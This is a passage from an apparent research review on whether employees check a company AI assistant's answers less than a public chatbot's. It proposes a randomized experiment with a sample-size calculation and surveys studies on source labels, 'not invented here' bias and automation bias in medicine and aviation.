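### An experiment that could settle it

Suppose an insurer recruits its own employees and gives each of them a work question, such as how long to keep the records of a complaint, along with a written answer. Each employee then has to submit a decision. A random half see the answer under the name and logo of the company's assistant, and the other half see the same words under the name of a public chatbot. Within each half, a second random draw determines whether an employee sees the right answer or a wrong one, such as five years when the policy requires seven.

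Everything else has to stay the same, including the layout, any warning, and how easy it is to open the link to the records policy. The participants need to be real employees of the organization whose logo they see, because people recruited online have no history with an invented insurer. They also need a reason to get the answer right, such as a small bonus, and checking should take some effort, such as spending a minute finding the clause. The insurer should tell them the correct rule as soon as they finish, so that nobody goes back to work believing the wrong one.

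The main outcome is whether the employee opens the policy before deciding. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) show how to record this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions each, displayed a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time, and used a browser extension to log every web page participants visited. Chat records alone would not be enough because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they contain what users say next but leave most of their private beliefs and later decisions unobserved. In those records, an employee who silently opens the policy in another window would look the same as one who believes the answer.

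Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately, and the design makes this possible. After each decision, the employee can rate how likely the answer was to be wrong. The log records whether they opened the policy, and the decision shows whether they found the error and acted on it.

Employees might check the company assistant less because they assume it has read the policy. To separate this assumption from other effects of the name, the researchers could tell half of each group that the tool had answered without access to company documents. If those employees checked both tools equally, the earlier difference probably came from a belief about access, which the company could correct by stating what the tool can open. If they still checked the company assistant less, the name would be affecting them in some other way,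 perhaps because they believed that someone had approved the tool or that nobody would blame them for using it.

A third group could see the answer with no name attached. Without this group, a difference in checking between the two names could mean that the company's name makes people check less, or that a name such as ChatGPT makes them check more because they have heard about its mistakes.

### How many people it would take

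The calculation needs a guess at how often people check when the answer comes from outside. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 47.7% of participants said that they always verify work-related output from chatbots, so 50% is a reasonable starting point, although people may check less than they say. Suppose that the company's name lowers this to 40%. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed under each name is approximately

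**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384**

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket is the random variation in the two groups' answers, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives 387, so the experiment needs about 390 people per group, or 780 for the two named groups. The optional third group, with no name, would bring the total to 1,170.

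A ten-point fall in checking is worth detecting because the extra errors would cost twice as much as the skipped checks saved, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a department with 1,000 answers. Smaller falls need much larger samples, and detecting one from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 people per arm. If only 20% of people check to begin with, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 200 per arm, but detecting a fall to 16%, which is the same proportional fall as in the main example, would take about 1,450.

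The figure of 390 people under each name covers right and wrong answers together. To detect the same ten-point fall among wrong answers alone, where a missed check does harm, the researchers would need 390 people under each name who saw a wrong answer. They could double the sample or show more people the wrong version. To test whether the name reduces checking of wrong answers more than of right ones, they would need about four times the original sample, or some 3,100 people, assuming the two effects differ by ten points.

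Asking each person several questions reduces the number of participants needed, but less than proportionally. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending largely on their existing attitudes. A person's sixth choice therefore adds little information to the first five. If each person's choices were uncorrelated, asking six questions would cut the requirement from 390 people per arm to about 65. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would still need about 225 per arm. Participants who caught one wrong answer might also start checking everything, so the first question would remain the cleanest test.

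Showing each participant only one of the two names is safer than showing both, although showing both would further reduce the number of participants needed, because each person would serve as their own comparison. Showing both would repeat a weakness of the German survey, where the trust gap appeared only among people who rated both chatbots. Employees who see both names may guess what the study is about and deliberately treat them alike or differently. The company that Ali and colleagues studied could easily find 780 participants among its own staff, but a smaller insurer would have to run the experiment jointly with others.

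## When internal or official sources are doubted more

Employees in the insurer's experiment could instead check the company assistant more than the public chatbot. Some evidence from outside the office suggests that an official name can make people more careful. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) found that health workers in rural India rejected nearly all wrong advice given in the health department's name, but accepted nearly all of it when it was presented as a story about a colleague.

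### Four versions of the same health advice

Wadhwa and colleagues studied 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who connect village households in Rajasthan with the public health system. The ASHAs averaged almost 15 years of experience, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers showed them still images of WhatsApp conversations with four invented chatbots, which gave the same advice but differed in name, picture and wording. For example, all four advised giving the BCG vaccine at birth. One stated this plainly, one added that 84% of local ASHAs did so, one attributed the advice to Radhika, a nearby ASHA, and one cited health department guidelines under the department's emblem.

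The workers liked the official version least. They chose it in 11 of 61 side-by-side comparisons, and chose the colleague's story in 53 of 61. One worker said the official version felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me".

Each worker then read four more answers and said whether she would follow them. About half of all the answers were wrong. Two of each worker's questions had a clear answer in the official rules. The other two were ambiguous because the rule clashed with local circumstances, such as a family opposing a mother's wish to give birth in a health facility.

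| Source of the advice | Clear cases: followed when right | Clear cases: followed when wrong | Ambiguous cases: followed when right | Ambiguous cases: followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most local ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Story about a colleague | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

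Wadhwa and colleagues measured calibrated trust as the share of right advice that workers followed minus the share of wrong advice that they followed. The health department's version scored 81.4 points in clear cases and 81.8 in ambiguous ones, against 26.3 and 32.4 for the neutral version. The colleague's story scored below zero in both kinds of case. Workers still followed about nine in ten of the right answers in the health department's version, so it did not make them more suspicious of everything.

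These percentages come from few answers. They imply that workers followed 1 of 11 wrong official answers in clear cases and 1 of 14 in ambiguous ones. If the answers are independent, the true rate for both kinds of case together could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. In the neutral version, workers followed 18 of the 33 wrong answers, which gives a range of about 38% to 70%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

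### Why the official wording made workers pause

In interviews, workers said they compared the official answers with what they had learned. One, who already knew the right answer, said the official style made her slow down and notice the mistake. Another said the formal wording reminded her of her training days. A friendly answer to a routine question felt more like a colleague agreeing, and one worker described her response to it as "just a quick yes".

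In ambiguous cases, some workers took the colleague's story as evidence. One read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. This rule was false and she had never heard of it, but she supposed it was a recent update because another ASHA had apparently given the same advice.

The official version may also have made wrong advice easier to recognize, a possible explanation the study did not test. One wrong answer claimed that health department guidelines told ASHAs not to insist if a family refused a birth in a health facility. A worker who knows the guidelines can tell that this is false. In the colleague's version, an ASHA at the local health centre had stopped counselling such a family, which could well be true even though it is bad advice. If this is why the official version did better, citing an official source would not help an employee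 who asks the company assistant about a rule they don't know.

The pause may also depend on the formal wording being unexpected. Such wording stands out on WhatsApp, which ASHAs mostly use to talk to colleagues and supervisors, but it is ordinary in an insurer's office. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the official style might stop prompting reflection once people are used to it, or might gain authority over time.

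The experiment recorded whether workers would follow the advice, not whether they looked anything up. It also changed the name, emblem and wording together, and included no version from an outside company. It is good evidence that people can judge official advice carefully, but it cannot show that they would check an official chatbot more than ChatGPT.

### Why managers may prefer outside ideas

Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, argue that managers can also value an idea less because it comes from inside their own organization. One of their cases was Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad restaurants. It admired a small rival, Zoopa, and borrowed from its menu, restaurant design and training materials. Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997, partly for its ideas, but then lost interest in them. Executives who had praised Zoopa's people as bright and creative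 now complained about its food costs and waste. Within three months, all three general managers who had come from Zoopa had left.

Xerox valued one idea more when it came from another company. Its researchers began work on Documents.com, a web service for printing, summarizing and translating documents, about three years before competitors offered anything similar. One executive called it an "ugly baby", and by 1999 Xerox had stopped funding it. Yet when Impresse, an outside firm, launched a similar service, Xerox sent two managers to consider a partnership or purchase.

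Menon and Pfeffer offer two main explanations. The first is that people can inspect internal work closely enough to see its flaws, while they see only the finished product of outside work. Before buying Zoopa, Fresh Choice saw only its food, service and atmosphere, but afterwards it also saw what the kitchens threw away. The second is status. A manager who adopts a colleague's idea admits that a competitor for promotion was right, whereas copying another company can look like alertness.

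They tested the status explanation by asking 110 business students to imagine running a hotel chain and evaluating two managers with similar results. One manager had copied services from another hotel in the chain and the other from a competitor. The students rated the manager who had copied the competitor as more competent (5.1 against 4.3 out of 7) and awarded that manager a bigger bonus ($57 against $42, out of $100). Preferring outside ideas can therefore help a manager's career even when the same idea is available more cheaply inside.

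Menon and Pfeffer describe their research as exploratory. In the restaurant case, if Zoopa's kitchens really were wasteful, Fresh Choice's lower opinion of them was partly a correction. A survey of 42 experienced managers found only a modest preference for learning from outside over learning between departments (4.3 against 3.9 out of 5). None of this research measured whether people were better at finding mistakes in internal ideas.

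### Internal rivals and "not invented here"

Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, studied rivalry more directly. The more threatened people felt by a rival in their own organization, the more they avoided that rival's ideas, whereas feeling more threatened by a rival at another company made them more interested in that rival's ideas. People also expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's idea than an external rival's.

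The participants were business students, according to Chicago Booth's summary, also titled *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*. They said how much time and money they would spend learning about an idea. Some first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. This made them more open to internal rivals' ideas and less eager for outside ones.

The health workers rejected wrong advice and kept most of the right advice, but someone who ignores a rival's ideas because of their source will miss the good ones too. In an office, ignoring ideas this way would produce underreliance without any extra checking.

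Other research describes a preference for inside knowledge. People with "not invented here" syndrome view knowledge from outside their group negatively and tend to reject it even when it would help. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) describes a German engineering association with over 3,100 member companies that invited outside solutions to six technical problems. The association received nearly 20 proposals for each problem, many of them feasible, but its members adopted none.

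Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 research and development employees, all of whom could recall a case of not-invented-here syndrome that had harmed their organization. In a separate survey of 565 projects, a more negative attitude toward a partner's knowledge was associated with using less of it and with less successful projects.

The same manager may have both tendencies. According to a summary in OBHDP, a journal about behaviour in organizations, studies by Hong, Venkataramani and Yang found that managers were more receptive to outside ideas when they feared falling behind competitors, and less receptive when they feared the ideas would not fit existing systems. The worry about fit tended to be stronger, which would favour a company assistant that already works with the company's files and software.

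### How far this applies to a company assistant

These management studies were about people's ideas, and their explanations apply only partly to AI answers. Few employees can inspect a language model, so the company assistant reaches them as a finished product, much as Impresse's service reached Xerox. If the assistant runs on the same commercial model as a public chatbot, staff can see no more of its workings than of the chatbot's.

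Staff can often see the material behind the answers. A claims handler who knows that nobody has updated the records policy for two years has good reason to doubt an assistant that quotes it. Employees may also catch mistakes about their own company more easily than mistakes about subjects they know less well. However, the German university's staff and students noticed fewer errors in their in-house chatbot than in ChatGPT.

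The rivalry explanation seems weaker, because the assistant is not competing with anyone for promotion. An employee might see it as a threat to their job, but a public chatbot could be just as threatening. The people who built the assistant may still be rivals. At Xerox, one of the Documents.com researchers suspected that the company's new internet division saw the project as competition. The insurer's claims department might similarly dismiss an assistant that the underwriting department built.

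The hotel scenario also suggests that managers might give an employee more credit for finding a clever outside tool than for using the one everybody has. Employees would then have a reason unrelated to accuracy to prefer the outside tool. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI.

"Not invented here" bias could make staff doubt an in-house assistant either less or more. The definition that Hannen and colleagues use covers knowledge from another department, field or region, as well as from another company. Staff in a branch office might therefore treat an assistant from head office as an outsider's product, even though it comes from their own company.

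### Experiments that change the label

Changing a source's label while keeping the content the same tests the effect of the source more directly. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some was labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Wrong advice led to worse diagnoses under both labels, so a lower opinion of a source evidently does not guarantee that people will catch its mistakes.

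Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Over Logic?* that labels had a large effect on how well people spotted bad arguments. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw every comment under the same label, or with no label.

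Without a label, people rated the fallacious comments at 2.40 out of 5 on average. The label "AI" made little difference (2.53), but the label "human" raised the rating to 3.35. Ratings of sound comments averaged about 3.8 and varied little between labels. The human label therefore shrank the gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to half a point. A label for a human with AI assistance had almost the same effect. People who saw either of these labels also spent about six seconds less on each comment.

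Nahar and colleagues kept the writing the same under every label, as it might be if a company assistant and a public chatbot ran on the same model. The difference arose more because the human label reassured people than because they were suspicious of AI. If a company's name reassures staff in the same way, they would check its assistant less.

Labels may matter less when the writing style also suggests a source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, had 285 US adults rate financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The recommendation was the same in each style, and the researchers varied the source label separately. People rated advice in the planner's style 0.33 standard deviations higher than advice in the AI style for being clear, well reasoned and relevant, and their concern that it was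 harmful or misleading was 0.25 standard deviations lower.

Labels had more limited effects. Compared with no label, an expert label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21. Its effect on trust was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. When people compared all three styles side by side without labels, 48% ranked the planner's first.

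Kapadia and colleagues did not include deliberately wrong recommendations, so their results cannot show whether people became worse at catching them. They do show that a professional style can make people less worried about the same recommendation. This need not conflict with the health workers' response to official wording, because advice in the planner's style included reasoning and weighed up options, while the health department's version stated what the rules required. The workers knew many of those rules.

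None of these three experiments compares in-house AI with outside AI. A company assistant and a public chatbot would both be labeled "AI", and an organization's name could affect people differently from a label that identifies the source as a human author or an expert.

### What might tip employees either way

Seeing how an assistant produced an answer should make staff more doubtful if it reveals a problem, such as an out-of-date policy among the sources. Otherwise, it may reassure them.

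Rivalry should matter mainly when staff associate the assistant with a particular team or colleague. Rivalry would make them more likely to dismiss the assistant's answers, but no better at telling which are wrong.

Past failures can also turn people away from an official channel. One ASHA stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for entering 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. Some experienced workers said they had become sceptical of instructions from above. Those with at least 15 years in the job were 16 points more likely to prefer one of the versions based on other ASHAs, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). An assistant's wrong answers to similar questions are a much better reason to doubt it than a supervisor's temper, which has no bearing on whether a vaccination schedule is correct.

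Tone could increase or reduce checking. A formal answer that cites a rule may prompt readers to check it against the rule if they know the rule and do not see such wording all day. An answer that reads like a professional's considered advice may instead reassure them.

The last condition is whether readers are accountable for the result. ASHAs answer for what happens to the families they advise, and one said the official wording reminded her that it was her duty to keep trying. The people who judged news comments received $4 for taking part, those who judged financial advice received $3, and neither group had much to lose by being wrong. In an office, an official tool might remind employees of their responsibility or give them someone else to blame. The insurer could help separate these effects in its experiment by telling half of the employees that they would have to justify their decision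 to a manager.

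## How people miss errors after an AI has answered

When the insurer's employee opens the records policy, the assistant's "five years" is already on the screen. Research on automation suggests several ways this can lead them to miss an error. They may anchor on the figure, meaning it pulls their own judgement towards it. They may search less and stop reading at the first line that seems to agree. Or they may turn their attention to the next complaint in the queue because this one looks finished. All of this can also happen with a public chatbot.

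### From the cockpit to the chatbot

Researchers first described these problems in aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in 1996, and two years later they and their colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" warning signs that had not been there, so people who believed an automated alert could also believe they had confirmed it.

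In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made omission errors because their vigilance declined. They made commission errors because they did not take contrary information into account and believed that the automated aid had better judgement than they did.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both kinds of overreliance by how people divide their limited attention. An employee with ten open complaints, for example, will tend to give less attention to whatever the assistant seems to handle well. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are susceptible too and that practice alone does not fix the problem.

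Most systems in this early research gave alarms or short recommendations, whereas a language model also writes a fluent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known result. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and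 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

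These figures compare how the radiologists did with wrong suggestions and with right ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Right suggestions probably helped the inexperienced group, which would make the gap larger than the harm from wrong ones. The system also got the first ten cases right, which gave everyone a good reason to trust it. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time.

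*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) is a smaller study that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With nine readers split into three groups, one expert who was unusually unwilling to defer to the AI could have affected the last result a good deal.

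Skill may not protect people from an AI's errors either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer prompts that marked suspicious areas for readers to examine. The prompts raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating readers.

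### Right judgements that turned wrong

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with the AI's figure on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires.

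In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38, 7% of the assessments, as automation bias. The AI still reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12.

Some of the 38 might have happened anyway. An expert who estimates 23% for an image one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later, and nobody made a second estimate without the AI for comparison.

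Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's figure (weight 0.44). For the same first estimate, an AI figure 10 points higher went with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. Some of this link would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI, because both were assessing the same tissue.

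Giving the AI's figure some weight is also sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one. The worry is that the experts moved towards the AI's figure even when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate. They gave it less weight in those cases but did not disregard it.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations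 for three of the cases.

Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. The statistically adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the three flawed cases, where the gap would average about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who did may have been larger. The training did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, and whether it helped at all is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

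Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern outside medicine. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it was right or wrong on each question. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, participants who could consult the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than those without AI when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong.

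Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after wrong answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a similar result for pathologists, whose average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident with the tool, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not vary with its accuracy.

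Higher confidence is useful when the AI is right, but an employee who no longer doubts the five-year figure has little reason to open the policy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

### Why the rates differ so much

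Published figures for how often wrong advice misleads people range from a few percent to about 80%. Much of that variation arises because researchers counted different things.

| Study | Where the errors came from | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers planted 12 among 40 suggestions | Wrong ratings, among mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 54.5% to 80.2%, depending on experience |
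| Rosbach and colleagues | A real model made them | Right judgements that turned wrong in line with the AI, among all assessments | 6.8% |
| The ChatGPT trial in Pakistan | Researchers planted them in three of six cases | Average loss in score over all six cases | 14.0 points |
| Shaw and Nave | Hidden instructions made the chatbot wrong | Loss in accuracy compared with having no AI, when the chatbot was wrong | 15 points |

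The pathology figure looks small partly because it divides by all 560 assessments. In many of those, the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong, so the AI could not have overturned a right judgement. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 140 of them, for example, the same 38 cases would give a rate of 27%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report enough data in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to calculate both rates. Physicians gave up a right answer in 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

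Other definitions include mistakes that the AI did not cause. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counts a case of automation bias whenever the resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone. The pathology study would not count that case, because the person's first judgement was already wrong.

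Planted errors also differ from a real model's errors because researchers can choose ones that are believable and large enough to change the diagnosis. A real model's mistakes include some that anyone would notice and some that make no practical difference. In the pathology study, an AI estimate of 60% for an image with 40% tumour cells was badly off but on the correct side of the 25% threshold, so it could not produce a case of automation bias.

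Difficulty also matters, because a reader who finds an image hard to judge has little evidence of their own to weigh against the suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of clinical decision support that identified the effort of verification and the way the system presents its advice as influences on automation bias. An employee can refute the five-year figure by reading one clause, but may need an hour to check whether a summary of a 90-page contract leaves anything out.

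The most useful rate for the insurer is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that staff accept. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is harder to interpret. A figure of 7% would be alarming if the assistant were wrong 8% of the time, because staff would be missing almost all of its errors, but reassuring if it were wrong half the time, because they would be catching most of them.

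### Why a mostly reliable tool weakens checking

Each time employees check an AI's answer and find no error, they become more convinced that checking is a waste of time. This is a reasonable inference, but people can make it after too few checks.

Suppose that the company assistant is wrong 4% of the time, twice the 2% threshold at which a $15 check pays for itself in the earlier example. A new employee does not know this and thinks that error rates of 4% and 0.4% are equally likely. Their best estimate is therefore 2.2%, and they begin by checking everything. If the first nine checks find nothing, their estimate falls just below 2%, and the rule then tells them to stop. A check catches three in four errors, so the chance of finding one is 3% each time, and the chance of finding none in nine checks is

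**0.97⁹ ≈ 76%**

About three in four new employees would thus stop checking an assistant that they should keep checking. They would do so without being lazy or biased, because the rule counts only the benefit of checking the current answer and leaves out what the check teaches them about the assistant. Nine checks that find no errors are weak evidence of a low error rate. An auditor would need 149 consecutive error-free answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. An employee who stops checking also stops collecting evidence, and may never hear about the errors that get through.

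A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that steady performance can make people miss failures. Participants watched an automated engine monitor while doing two other simulated flight tasks. For some, the monitor's reliability stayed constant, and for others it varied. After about 20 minutes, those whose monitor had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. When watching the monitor was their only task, people caught its failures efficiently under both conditions. A good record therefore seems most risky when people have other work to attend to, as they do in nearly any office.

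Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, looked for a similar relationship in ordinary work. They recruited 319 knowledge workers online and collected 936 examples of tasks in which the workers had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. Some said they relied on the AI for routine or low-stakes tasks.

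The survey cannot show that confidence made anyone careless. Some workers may have been confident because the AI was good at the task, in which case thinking less about its output was sensible. The survey's definition of critical thinking also covered more than checking, including setting goals and refining prompts. For tasks such as finding information, workers said they put less effort into gathering it but more into verifying it.

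The workers reported all of this themselves, after the researchers gave them examples of critical thinking to help them recognize it. As the pilots' false memories show, people can be wrong about what they checked. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have examined it carefully and decided it was fine. Nobody compared the workers' reports with the accuracy of their work.

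### Evidence that people do not simply defer

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no sign of automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed the advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

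The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but it did not reproduce the stereotype effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to decide who was wrongly claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. The evidence for selective use of advice therefore comes from the second experiment, not the one with civil servants.

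These results conflict less with the medical studies than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, while Dratsch and colleagues asked whether wrong advice leads people into error. Wrong advice can mislead people even if they don't defer more to an algorithm. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, it harmed diagnoses whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. If people also check less when an answer fits what they expect, a claims handler might examine a fraud warning closely for one customer and accept it at once for another.

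People can also underuse good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well alone, but physicians with access to it did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources. In a later trial by the same group, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient-care tasks, though the physicians took longer.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring than evidence from tests with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA. To find out whether physicians were adopting its output, the researchers tested whether software could distinguish between notes from PreA-assisted consultations and other physicians' notes. The software did little better than guessing, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis,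 tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The comparison also does not show what physicians would have done if the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

### Workload, time pressure and accountability

The 1993 monitoring experiment is evidence that competing tasks weaken checking, but a heavier workload does not always have this effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither more complex cases nor interruptions changed how much wrong computer advice misled medical students. However, the students still handled one prescription at a time. An employee who has to watch several things at once may be in a situation more like the cockpit.

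The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Experts overturned a right judgement 19 times both with and without the countdown. But the AI's weight in their estimates rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. In the cases where they went wrong, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

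In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure made people less accurate overall. Correct chatbot answers made up for some of the loss, but wrong answers still did harm. A tight deadline therefore makes a good assistant more useful, but people remain exposed to its errors. Workers in the knowledge-work survey also named time pressure as a reason for thinking less critically.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in an experiment that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This agrees with the earlier cost calculation. Dratsch also recommended accountability in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, though the mammography experiment did not test it.

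It may be hard to make people feel accountable. In the 1998 study with pilots, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. This raised accuracy overall, but accuracy still fell when the chatbot was wrong. The experiment combined the two measures, so it does not show how much either would achieve alone.

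The evidence on other working conditions is weaker. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study, reports that German trainees in general practice thought having few colleagues to ask made them more likely to accept an AI's suggestion without cross-checking. No experiment appears to have tested how usage targets, which some employers set to encourage staff to use AI, affect checking. These targets make staff accountable for using the tool, whereas the accountability that helped in Skitka's experiment was for getting the right result. A manager who counts prompts per week but never looks at errors might therefore reduce checking.

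### What carries over to a company assistant

Almost none of these experiments varied who owned the system. The radiologists believed they were testing a new AI product, the physicians in Pakistan had advice from ChatGPT, and the pathologists used a researchers' model. People followed wrong advice in all of these settings, so staff can miss a company assistant's errors even if they don't give it extra trust because it belongs to their employer.

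An insurer should therefore not assume that an employee who reads every answer will catch most of the wrong ones. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, likewise says that human review of AI output in hospitals depends on people reviewing it effectively and consistently, which they sometimes don't. Experienced and trained staff can miss errors too, though experience has usually helped.

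Putting the company's name on an AI tool could lead staff to miss more errors, but the size of any effect may depend on how many they already miss. If staff accept 80% of a public chatbot's wrong answers, the company's name can add at most 20 percentage points, whereas if they accept 20%, it could add up to 80. An experiment that found no effect among people who hardly ever checked would therefore be weak evidence about people who check carefully.

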